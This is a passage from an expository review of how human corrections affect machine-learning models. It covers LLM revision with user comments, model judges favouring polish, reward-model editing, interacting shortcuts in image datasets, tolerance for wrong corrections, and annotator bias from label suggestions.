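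- One reversed a logical condition, so that a program would install only if the user was *not* an administrator.

The same model wrote short comments in the style of a user. Some explained how to fix the fault, others only said what was wrong, and the vaguest just said that the answer was wrong. Two other models then revised the faulty answers with or without a comment. These are the shares of faults they repaired:

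| Model revising the answer | No comment | "It's wrong" | What is wrong | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

The two middle columns come from smaller samples. The paper's text gives lower figures for the small model (42.7% without a comment and 77.9% with the fix), but the direction is the same. The large model could repair most faults unaided, so the comments made a difference in a minority of cases. The comments were also always right, because the model that inserted the fault had written them.

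Real users make mistakes, so the researchers also took 1,000 comments from actual conversations. They excluded personal preferences, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and kept comments that should apply to anyone asking the same question. With these comments, the large model resolved 89% of the complaints instead of 70%, and the small model 53% instead of 26%. But a complaint counted as resolved if the new answer did what the user asked, so a model that gave in to a mistaken complaint could count as a success. The automatic scores also agreed poorly with human checks on this data. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted faults.

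### Why model judges missed the repairs

Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the large model's revisions of the planted faults, it picked the version written without a comment 37.8% of the time and the version written with one 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. However, the versions written with a comment had the higher repair rate.

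Some of those choices were reasonable, because both versions had often repaired the fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at the cases where only the version with the comment had repaired it. The judge still picked the repaired answer in only 54.6% of the large model's planted cases and 34% of its cases from real conversations. For the small model, the figures were about 81% and 54%.

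One of their two explanations is that models struggle to recognise a repair they could not have made themselves. To test this, they used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the small model's answers. It picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same fault unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed the comment.

The other explanation is that the judge favoured style over content. Revisions made with a comment more often changed the content, while those made without one more often improved tone or formatting, which the judge seemed to reward. When the original answer and the faulty one differed in little besides the fault, the same judge picked the original at least 96.6% of the time. So it could detect most of the faults, but apparently gave them too little weight when the wrong answer was more polished. A reward model trained on its choices would learn to use polish as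 a shortcut, and users' corrections would look useless.

### Editing the reward model directly

A developer can find out what a reward model favours and change it without collecting thousands of new comparisons. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest which features made one answer score higher than another. They checked each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even after training, fewer than half of the suggested features changed the reward as expected both when added and when removed. To correct the reward model, they added suspected biases to losing answers, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had. This improved results on tests of known shortcuts and largely preserved general performance.

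*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only the reward model's last step, which multiplies a list of numbers representing the answer by a list of weights. It uses 784 pairs of good and faulty answers about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers. A language model then added faults such as invented authority or missing caveats, and law students reviewed the pairs. For the pairs that fool the reward model, the method averages the difference between the faulty and good answers, then removes the part of the weights that lies along this average difference.

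Suppose two numbers represent an answer's accuracy and confident tone, and their weights are (1, 2). A good answer, (2, 0), scores 2, and a confident but faulty one, (1, 1), scores 3. The difference between them is (−1, 1). Removing the part of the weights that lies along this difference leaves (1.5, 1.5), which gives both answers a score of 3. For the good answer to score higher, the edit has to remove more than that. Removing 1.25 times as much gives weights of (1.625, 1.375), and the good answer then scores 3.25 and the faulty one 3.

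All eight reward models in the study needed an overshoot, of between 1.1 and 2.5 times. On the faults it targeted, the method made the models prefer the good answer more often, by an average of 21.1 percentage points. One model improved from 46.5% to 82.9%, but its score on a separate set of hard mathematics comparisons fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. An overshoot also makes the model favour whatever distinguishes the good examples from the faulty ones. If the attorneys' answers shared an irrelevant habit that the faulty versions lacked, the edit would reward that habit too.

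Not every edit repairs an error. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a change to a reward can introduce a requirement that conflicts with the training data.

Ordinary users can make edits in plain language. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked 450 people to choose between responses to moral dilemmas and 449 to choose between films. Each person made 20 choices. In some groups, the system followed each choice with three guesses about the reasons, such as a love of emotional depth. Participants either kept or removed each guess, or changed its level on a five-point scale. The researchers compared models that used these edits with models that used only the choices:

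| Task and type of edit | Change in accuracy on other choices | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films, change the level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Positive numbers in the last column mean that people preferred the profile that used their edits. The edits improved predictions in three of the four groups. The fourth group, who kept or removed guesses about films, clearly preferred the edited profile, although it predicted their choices no better. They may have been judging whether the profile matched what they had just told the system.

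## What wrong and incomplete corrections do to a model

Most models rely on several shortcuts at once, and a teacher usually notices only some of them. Correcting one shortcut can lower accuracy on some inputs even when the correction is right, because that shortcut may have been cancelling the effect of another. A wrong correction, such as keeping the label on a photograph of a bird after an edit has changed the bird, does more damage if the model can still rely on other shortcuts.

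### Two shortcuts in one picture

Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a city or country background, with an object beside it, such as a stop sign or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both fail to match it in only 0.25% of pictures.

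They then gave four correction methods labels for the background but not for the object. A feature is "reversed" below when it points to the wrong kind of car. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with pictures like those in training:

| Method | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
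| Domain-independent training | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Equal-sized groups | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Retraining the last layer | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |

With labels for the background alone, all four methods reduced the loss from the background but increased the loss from the object. Labels for the object alone had the opposite effect. With labels for both, all four methods reduced both losses, but accuracy on pictures like those in training fell from 97.6% to between 71.1% and 91.6%.

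Methods that try to identify the shortcut automatically had the same problem. "Just Train Twice" trains a model briefly, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. When the first model was trained for one pass through the data, it relied mostly on the background, so the method reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object. With two passes, the opposite happened.

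The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Repainting the training pictures in other styles made a network rely less on texture, but the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures.

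A teacher can easily miss this kind of side effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that evaluations mostly check whether a model avoids known shortcuts. Li and colleagues asked for a theory of the effect. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for correcting several shortcuts in transformers but still lists how the shortcuts interact as unknown.

### Why a correct fix can cause new errors

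Alavi offers such a theory in *Peel, Don't Whack*. It treats each feature as a vote for one label. If a feature agrees with the label in a share r of the training examples, its reliability is r and its vote has a weight of

log(r / (1 − r))

A reliability of 0.5 gives a weight of zero, 0.80 gives 1.39 and 0.95 gives 2.94. The model's score for the right label is the core feature's weight, plus the weights of the shortcuts that match the label, minus the weights of those that are reversed. The model is right when the score is above zero. Correcting a shortcut sets its weight to zero.

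Suppose the bird has a reliability of only 0.80, perhaps because leaves often hide it. The background has a reliability of 0.95, and a photographer's signature has 0.88, which gives it a weight of 1.99. These are the scores when the bird itself points to the right label:

| Photograph | No correction | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match | 6.32 | 3.38 | 1.39 |
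| Only the background is reversed | 0.43 | 3.38 | 1.39 |
| Only the signature is reversed | 2.34 | −0.61 (wrong) | 1.39 |
| Both are reversed | −3.55 (wrong) | −0.61 (wrong) | 1.39 |

The original model got photographs with a reversed signature right only because the background outweighed the signature. Once the birdwatcher corrects the background, the signature outweighs the bird, and her model now fails on two kinds of photograph instead of one, although she made no mistake. If she stopped there, she might reasonably conclude that the correction was a bad idea, but correcting the signature too would fix every case.

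Correcting a shortcut that matches the label makes a right answer wrong if the old score was positive but no larger than that shortcut's weight. Each correction also raises the lowest possible score, which occurs when every remaining shortcut is reversed. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls in this model, though accuracy in other groups may. The teacher doesn't have to correct everything. If the bird's reliability were 0.95, the bird would outvote the signature on its own.

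The rule depends on strong assumptions:

- The model is linear and learns from unlimited data, with no penalty on large weights.
- The two labels are equally common.
- Once the label is known, the features agree or disagree with it independently of one another.
- The teacher's edits randomise the corrected shortcuts in every training example.

The last assumption is the least realistic for a human teacher. When Alavi edited only half the examples in a simulation, the corrected shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. So a half-finished correction may cause fewer new errors, but only because it leaves more of the old shortcut in place.

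### Birds with watermarks

To test the rule on photographs, Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. The background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures, and the presence or absence of a "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark matches it in 90%. Each test group contains both kinds of bird. These are a standard network's accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Correction | Both match | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
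|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Correcting the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was reversed. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring group in each run still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. For most purposes the correction is worth making, but not for someone whose photographs often have misleading watermarks and ordinary backgrounds.

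Li and colleagues describe such losses as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut, but the bird results fit the voting explanation at least as well. After the watermark correction, changing the background moved the network's score by 5.0, up from 4.4, and swapping the bird moved it by 11.2, up from 9.3. The background had not gained influence relative to the bird, yet accuracy on reversed backgrounds fell by 5.7 points.

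The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Twelve of the 16 comparisons between groups changed by at least one point, all in the predicted direction. But the average weights in this network imply that the bird should outweigh both shortcuts combined, so the network's classification of a typical picture should not have changed. The changes must have come from less typical pictures.

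A harder test used small pictures of cats and dogs with four shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. The uncorrected network scored 99.2% on pictures like those in training and 0% in its worst group. Correcting one shortcut raised the worst-group score to 0.1%, two to 0.7% and three to 6.3%, averaged over the possible choices of which to correct, while correcting all four raised it to 70.9%. A teacher judging progress by this score would probably have given up before the last correction. When all four shortcuts were corrected but only half the pictures were edited, the score was 40.3%. Editing only half made little difference on the bird photographs.

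Correcting another shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on pictures whose reversed shortcuts had already been corrected, although the prediction was no change. Most of the drop came when the last shortcut was corrected. Cats and dogs are hard to tell apart at this size, and the matching shortcuts had been helping the network classify pictures it would have got wrong from the animal alone. Accuracy on pictures like those in training fell from 99.2% to 73.0%, close to what the network could achieve from the animal alone.

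### What a removed feature was contributing

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features determine the answer perfectly. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) trace this to how training selects one of the many rules that fit the data. They analyse noiseless linear regression with more weights than the data can determine.

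A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right score for a bird is twice the webbing of its feet plus twice the flatness of its bill. The only training photograph shows a bird with webbing 1 and flatness 0, so its score is 2. The amount of water in the picture, measured from the average, is 1. Many sets of weights fit this photograph, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The model then sees a bird with webbing 0 and flatness 1, whose right score is also 2:

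| Model | Weights for webbing, flatness and water | Prediction with water at 1 | Prediction with water at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses water | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Water removed | 2, 0, none | 0 | 0 |

Neither model has learned anything about bills. But water carries some information about flat-billed birds when they are on water, so removing it increases the error for those birds from 1 to 2. For flat-billed birds on land, removing it reduces the error from 3 to 2. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on whether the birds the model is later used on are on water or on land.

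Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even in balanced data, where each label occurs equally often with each value of that feature. Removing it can also make a model more vulnerable to other spurious features. In experiments with toxic comments and celebrity portraits, they found similar effects in non-linear models. Robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled data, let them remove spurious features without lowering overall accuracy.

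### How many false accepts are too many

All the corrections so far were right. Now suppose the birdwatcher reviews edited photographs and sometimes approves one in which the software has turned a duck into a pheasant. The picture keeps the label "water bird", so the core feature, the bird's appearance, is now paired with the wrong label.

Let p be the core feature's reliability, and let δ be the share of approved edits that are false accepts. A false accept turns a bird that agreed with its label into one that disagrees, and the other way round. The model therefore learns from data in which the bird's reliability is

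p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1)

The hardest photographs are those in which every uncorrected shortcut is reversed. The model gets them right only if the evidence from the bird outweighs the combined evidence from those shortcuts. Let s be the shortcuts' combined reliability, the chance that a label is right given only that all of them point to it. With no shortcuts left, s is 0.5. With one, s is that shortcut's reliability. With several, their odds multiply. For example, reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80 correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, which multiply to 36 to 1, so s is 0.973.

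The bird wins if p − δ(2p − 1) is greater than s. Rearranging gives the tolerance for false accepts that Alavi derives:

δ < (p − s) / (2p − 1)

For a core feature with a reliability of 0.95, the limits are:

| Uncorrected shortcuts | Combined reliability, s | Tolerance for false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One of 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.167 |
| One of 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.056 |
| One of 0.90 and one of 0.80 | 0.973 | Below zero |

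A tolerance below zero means that the model fails on the hardest photographs even if the teacher never makes a mistake. If she can correct only one of the two shortcuts, she should correct the stronger one, which leaves a tolerance of about 17% instead of 6%. With no shortcuts left to correct, she could be wrong almost half the time without the model failing, because it has no other feature to rely on.

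The formula uses the same linear model as the voting rule and also assumes that false accepts occur at random. In simulations that met these conditions, the models' failure rates were within 0.01 of the predicted rates.

The limit can be much lower when the training data contain no exceptions. Suppose the bird and the signature both match the label in every photograph. The birdwatcher has corrected the background but not the signature, and she approves one pheasant labelled "water bird" with a water-bird signature. Ignoring the background, that picture is identical to a genuine pheasant with a water-bird signature, which she wants the model to classify correctly. A model that fits her mistake must misclassify the genuine pheasant.

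In a simulation of this kind, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A strong enough penalty on large weights let the model tolerate up to 30 false accepts, because it no longer had to fit every example. A single genuine photograph with a reversed signature also keeps the model from ignoring the bird completely.

### False accepts in image networks

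Alavi then added false accepts to the watermarked bird photographs by pasting in a bird of the other kind and keeping the label. Worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

| False accepts | Only the background corrected | Both shortcuts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 63.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 78.9% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 78.9% |

With only the background corrected, a 5% rate of false accepts was enough to eliminate the benefit. The network scored 63.4%, slightly below its score of 66.5% before any correction. When Alavi swapped the birds in test pictures, the share that the network classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%.

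The network scored 78.9% in the last column only because it had started calling every bird a land bird, and land birds make up 78.9% of the test pictures. Each group contains both kinds of bird, so the score doesn't show that the network got every water bird wrong.

The formula had predicted tolerances of 10% with the watermark uncorrected and 50% with both shortcuts corrected, which were far too high. It assumes that labels are equally common. Land birds were more common here, so the model could fall back on guessing "land bird", and fewer wrong corrections were enough to make it ignore the evidence. Allowing for the imbalance gives about 3% and 21%, which fit the results. But Alavi worked out this adjustment after seeing the original predictions fail, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. The cats and dogs data showed no sharp threshold. With all four shortcuts corrected,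 worst-group accuracy fell gradually, from 73.3% to 54.7% at 30% false accepts.

Training also penalized the networks in the table for giving different outputs before and after an edit. This is sensible if the edit changed only the background, but if it changed the bird, the penalty teaches the network to ignore birds. Without the penalty, the fully corrected network scored 96.9% at 10% false accepts instead of 85.9%.

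A program inserted the mistakes at a chosen rate, and elsewhere in the study other models checked the edits, so no person approved any of them. One of these models, CLIP, accepted 79% to 92% of the edits in which another network had painted over the object itself. The experiments show how a given rate of false accepts affects a network, but not how often a birdwatcher or a pathologist would wrongly accept an edit.

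Real false accepts are also unlikely to be random. In a test on sentence pairs, software searching for rewrites that changed a classifier's answer first settled on the type with the highest estimated rate of false accepts. Edits that change the right answer are likely to change a competent model's answer too. Methods such as CFKD, which show a teacher only edits that flip the prediction, may therefore give her more opportunities for false accepts than a random sample would.

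### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, compared several faults in the training data for one class, automobiles, in a ten-class image task. A network trained on clean pictures recognised about 90% of automobiles. After 50 more rounds of training with each fault, it recognised these shares of clean test pictures:

| Fault in the automobile pictures | Automobiles recognised |
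|---|---|
| Random wrong labels on about half of them | 92.7% |
| Right labels, but a small marker in the corner of every picture | 61.9% |
| Wrong labels that depend on the network's own predictions | 23.0% |

Random errors did almost no harm, probably because they were spread over nine other classes and "automobile" remained the most common label. The marker did far more damage, although every label was right, because the network came to rely on it and the test pictures lacked it. In the last case, a program replaced the correct label with a wrong one about half the time. It confirmed the network's answer if that was wrong, and otherwise chose the wrong class the network rated most likely. The results varied widely between runs, but a teacher who tends to approve whatever the model suggests could reinforce its mistakes in a similar, milder way.

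A language model learned a consistent error just as readily. Zhang and colleagues trained one on arithmetic problems and multiplied the answer by 1.25 whenever the question involved percentages, ratios or fractions. Accuracy on those questions fell from 67% to about 6%, while accuracy on the rest fell only from 77% to about 70%. The training error kept shrinking because the model was learning the answers it was given, including the wrong ones.

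### Which counterexamples undo a shortcut

The same study asked how much evidence it takes to reverse an established error. One experiment imitated a scientific search, in which a model picks locations to measure and looks for the most valuable region. Region A was broad and easy to find, while region B was narrow, remote and slightly better. After 332 measurements, the model ranked A above B in all 19 runs that the researchers kept for this purpose. They then added accurate measurements from different places:

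| Measurements added | At random | Near B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 runs corrected | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

One measurement at the exact centre of B corrected every run but did not improve the model's predictions elsewhere. In one run, a single measurement near B fixed the ranking, two broke it again and five restored it, so one successful correction may not last.

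The other experiment returned to the network that had learned to recognise automobiles by a marker. Adding the marker to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The researchers retrained it with sets of 10, 50 or 200 pictures. About half of each set showed other things with the marker and their true labels, and the rest were automobiles without it. A control set used the same pictures with no markers:

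| Pictures in the set | Predictions changed by the marker, after counterexamples | After the control set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 25.7% |

Training on fifty pictures, only about half of them with the marker, removed most of the network's dependence on the marker and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. Quadrupling the set helped much less, and the marker still affected the network about five times as often as a clean network. The control set helped a little, perhaps because every update also replayed 5,000 ordinary pictures per round, but a larger control set helped no more than a small one.

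Zhang and colleagues also gave the counterexamples to networks that had never learned the shortcut, and overall accuracy never fell by more than one point. So, unlike false accepts, unnecessary counterexamples did little harm as long as their labels were correct.

In both experiments the researchers knew in advance what the model had got wrong. A teacher who suspected the wrong feature would be closer to the control condition. Even if she added more accurate, correctly labelled pictures, they would barely weaken the real shortcut.

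## How a teacher's assumptions enter the model

Some corrections rest on assumptions that a teacher may not notice she is making, such as beliefs about causes, choices of categories, and judgements about which features should count. Some of these assumptions can't be checked against a right answer, whereas anyone who knows birds can point out that a pheasant labelled "water bird" is a mistake.

A birdwatcher who teaches a model to sort birds into "water" and "land" makes three kinds of assumption. First, she believes that the ducks in her pictures appear on ponds because photographers wait for them there. This is the only one of the three that evidence alone can settle, and she could check it by comparing her pictures with those from automatic cameras in other places. Second, she has chosen the two categories. She could observe how often herons swim, but that wouldn't settle whether herons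 belong with ducks. Third, she judges that the model should ignore the pond. Birders use habitat as a clue when a bird is too far away to see well, so a model that counts distant birds for a survey might reasonably use it too. She can measure how often the pond misleads the model, but whether to accept those errors depends on what the model is for.

Researchers rarely define spurious associations causally. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12 (4%). More often, researchers considered whether a feature generalises to new data (44%), is relevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or is something a person would use (18%). Some papers used more than one of these criteria.

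The standards for calling an association spurious can conflict. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phases of the moon, so one is useful for predicting the other even though neither causes the other. The choice of categories can also determine which features count as relevant. Bell and Wang point out that ImageNet has a class for "tench", a fish, but none for "angler". A person proudly holding a tench therefore counts as background, although the photographer might have considered the person the subject.

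### A classifier for men and women

Satriani and colleagues, who combined the gradient penalty with counterexamples, wanted to reduce gender bias in a model that classifies people in photographs as male or female. They used pictures from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. It has no gender labels, so the first author added them by hand. The team left out pictures that showed several people or in which gender was unclear because of the lighting, an obstruction or a lack of distinctive features. This left 1,830 pictures, half labelled male and half female.

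The labels record how each person looked to one annotator, so "accuracy" in this study means agreement with that annotator's impressions. Excluding the unclear pictures also removed the people who fit the two categories least well. A finished classifier would still label such people male or female, but the test doesn't measure how it would label them. Satriani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that binary gender is an over-simplification, which they adopted to keep the task and its results simple.

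One study used MS COCO's outlines of people in place of a teacher's marks. Everything inside the outline counted as relevant, including clothing. The researchers therefore expected some clothing-based bias, which they describe as part of the stereotyping they want to address. But their counterexamples change only the area outside the outline, and the penalty discourages the model only from using that area, so neither discourages it from relying on a skirt or a necktie. With the background less useful, the model might rely more on clothing, though the study did not measure this.

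The score for explanations contains the same judgement. It is the DICE score, which compares the highlighted region X with the outline Y:

DICE = 2 × (area in both X and Y) / (area of X + area of Y)

Suppose a person fills 1,000 pixels, of which 800 are clothing and 100 are face. A heatmap that highlights only the clothing scores 2 × 800 / 1,800, or 0.89. A heatmap that highlights only the face scores 2 × 100 / 1,100, or 0.18. A model that relied only on clothing could therefore score much higher than one that relied on faces.

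The researchers ran 22 experiments with corrections on their chosen network. In each round they picked five pictures, either those the network was unsure about or those it classified correctly with high confidence, and in the counterexample runs they added one, three or five altered copies of each. These are some of the results:

| Correction | Accuracy | DICE | Men's share of errors | Women's share of errors |
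|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.58% | 0.316 | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples, unsure pictures, 1 copy | 75.42% | 0.343 | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| Counterexamples, unsure pictures, 5 copies | 71.19% | 0.229 | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| Counterexamples, confident pictures, 3 copies | 64.41% | 0.422 | 47.1% | 52.9% |
| Counterexamples, confident pictures, 5 copies | 66.10% | 0.502 | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Counterexamples and penalty, confident pictures, 1 copy | 73.32% | 0.487 | 47.1% | 52.9% |

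The explanations matched the outlines best with five copies of confidently classified pictures, but accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. The model may have lost accuracy because it stopped using a helpful background, as with the agar behind the sugar beet leaves. The copies may also have harmed its learning, since they had inverted or oddly coloured backgrounds that no real photograph has. Testing on pictures in which background and gender were unrelated could have shown which explanation was right, but the study used only one dataset. The combined method achieved almost the same overlap with a much smaller loss of accuracy, so a large loss was not inevitable.

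The gain to 75.42% is too small to mean much. The paper reports a test set of 257 pictures, which would make the gain about two pictures. However, the accuracies without correction and with counterexamples all correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 118. The paper's stated split also leaves out 118 of the 1,830 pictures. If the test set had 118 pictures, the gain was one picture and the fall to 66.1% was ten.

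Satriani and colleagues count the more even split of errors as a sign of greater fairness. With five copies of confident pictures, women's share of errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%, but the total number of errors rose by a third. Assuming the test set had equal numbers of men and women, the error rate rose from about 27% to 35% for women and from about 23% to 33% for men. The gap narrowed because the error rate rose more for men than for women. Whether that is an improvement is another judgement, which depends on what fairness is supposed to achieve.

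The researchers also acknowledge that they simulated the user's feedback, relied on outlines more precise than most people would draw, and did not test the methods on other data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A correction can depend on all three kinds of assumption at once. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. These patients did die less often than others. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues credit that care for the lower death rate.

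The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, scoring 0.86 on one dataset, where logistic regression scored 0.77 and guessing would score 0.5. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, but they couldn't see what else it had learned. It might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women had received extra care too.

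Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and a doctor can see each score as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and they suggest either deleting its graph or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk score.

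Suppose that 10% of patients without asthma die. Among those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care, but 20% would die if they stayed at home. An insurer predicting deaths under existing care needs the 5% figure, so "correcting" the association between asthma and lower risk would make its predictions worse. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the 20% figure. Caruana's (2022) slides for a talk describe the original model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone bases treatment on it.

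Deleting the graph also gives the hospital the wrong number, because the model would then treat a patient with asthma like a similar patient without it and predict a risk of about 10%, half the true figure. Redrawing the graph could produce 20%, but an expert would have to supply that number, and nobody could check it against the records if almost no patients with asthma stayed at home. Researchers could get the missing data by assigning care at random, but Caruana and colleagues say this is usually unethical.

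The explanation about intensive care is itself a belief about causes, and later evidence complicates it. Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* covers about 227,000 people in US hospitals in 2012 with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. After statistical adjustment, those with asthma had 59% lower odds of dying in hospital, but also 20% lower odds of entering intensive care, so more intensive care can't easily explain their better survival. Hospitals may have admitted people with asthma when they were less ill, or asthma or its treatment may offer some protection. The figures don't refute the older explanation, because they come from a different period and include only people already in hospital.

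A teacher who has seen one such case may also start to see the same problem everywhere. In the same model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues again suspected that early or aggressive care was the reason. They proposed to investigate before editing those graphs. A hurried expert could instead change every surprising graph until the model contained only what she already believed.

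### Learning the annotator

Teachers also pass on habits they don't know they have. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three language datasets written by paid workers. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions, and the most prolific writer wrote 24% of them.

When the researchers added the writer's identity to each example, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA (a set of everyday questions), though this last gain was not statistically significant. BERT could also identify many of the prolific writers from their text alone. Its F1 scores for the five most prolific ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, but none exceeded 0.5 on MNLI.

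They then tested BERT on writers whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups of new writers was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, so the size of these drops is uncertain. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, with drops of up to about 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

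Geva and colleagues checked whether some people simply write harder questions. They took each of the most prolific writers in turn, removed all of that writer's examples from training, and then put 10% to 30% back. On both question-answering datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. Training on examples of a writer's style should not make hard questions that much easier, so BERT had probably learned the style. On MNLI, which had far more examples and a more even spread of writers, the change was marginal.

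The birdwatcher is the only person who annotates her photographs, just as the first author was the only annotator in the gender study. In both cases, part of the test score may come from the model learning one person's habits.

### When suggestions shape the labels

When a tool such as PICL fills in labels with the model's guesses, wrong guesses that the teacher accepts can end up in both the next model's training data and the test labels. People who rate language model outputs can reinforce a model's existing tendencies in a similar way.

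Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 students to sort tweets by their attitude to government measures against the pandemic. The labels were "unrelated", "comment", "support" and "refute". Seven students saw no suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled, and seven saw suggestions from a model that retrained on their own labels in the second round. On 60 control tweets with expert labels, they did as follows:

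| Suggestions | Accuracy | Agreement between students (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0.48 |
| From a fixed model | 91% | 0.78 |
| From a retrained model | 83% | 0.65 |

The gap between the last two groups was already there in the first round, before any retraining, so retraining did not cause it. The suggestions clearly helped. But the control tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to build the model, and 94% to 97% of the suggestions on them were right. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model had been only 68% accurate. The test therefore shows that students benefit from good suggestions, but provides much less evidence about how they handle bad ones.

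Students with the fixed model accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, which is some evidence that they stayed critical. Beck and colleagues found no general increase in bias from retraining, but large differences between individuals. They excluded one student who accepted almost every suggestion in under a second. That was reasonable for a study of people doing the task properly, but in a real project, such a person may go unnoticed.

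A larger and newer experiment gives more cause for concern. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from community conversations. The main task used 20 themes from discussions about Covid-19 in New York, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The overlap between the workers' labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and 81% to 87% when workers saw GPT-4's labels first.

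The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels. The average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels people chose unaided and 0.79 against the labels people chose after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations, because the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. Workers with suggestions were no faster but felt more confident.

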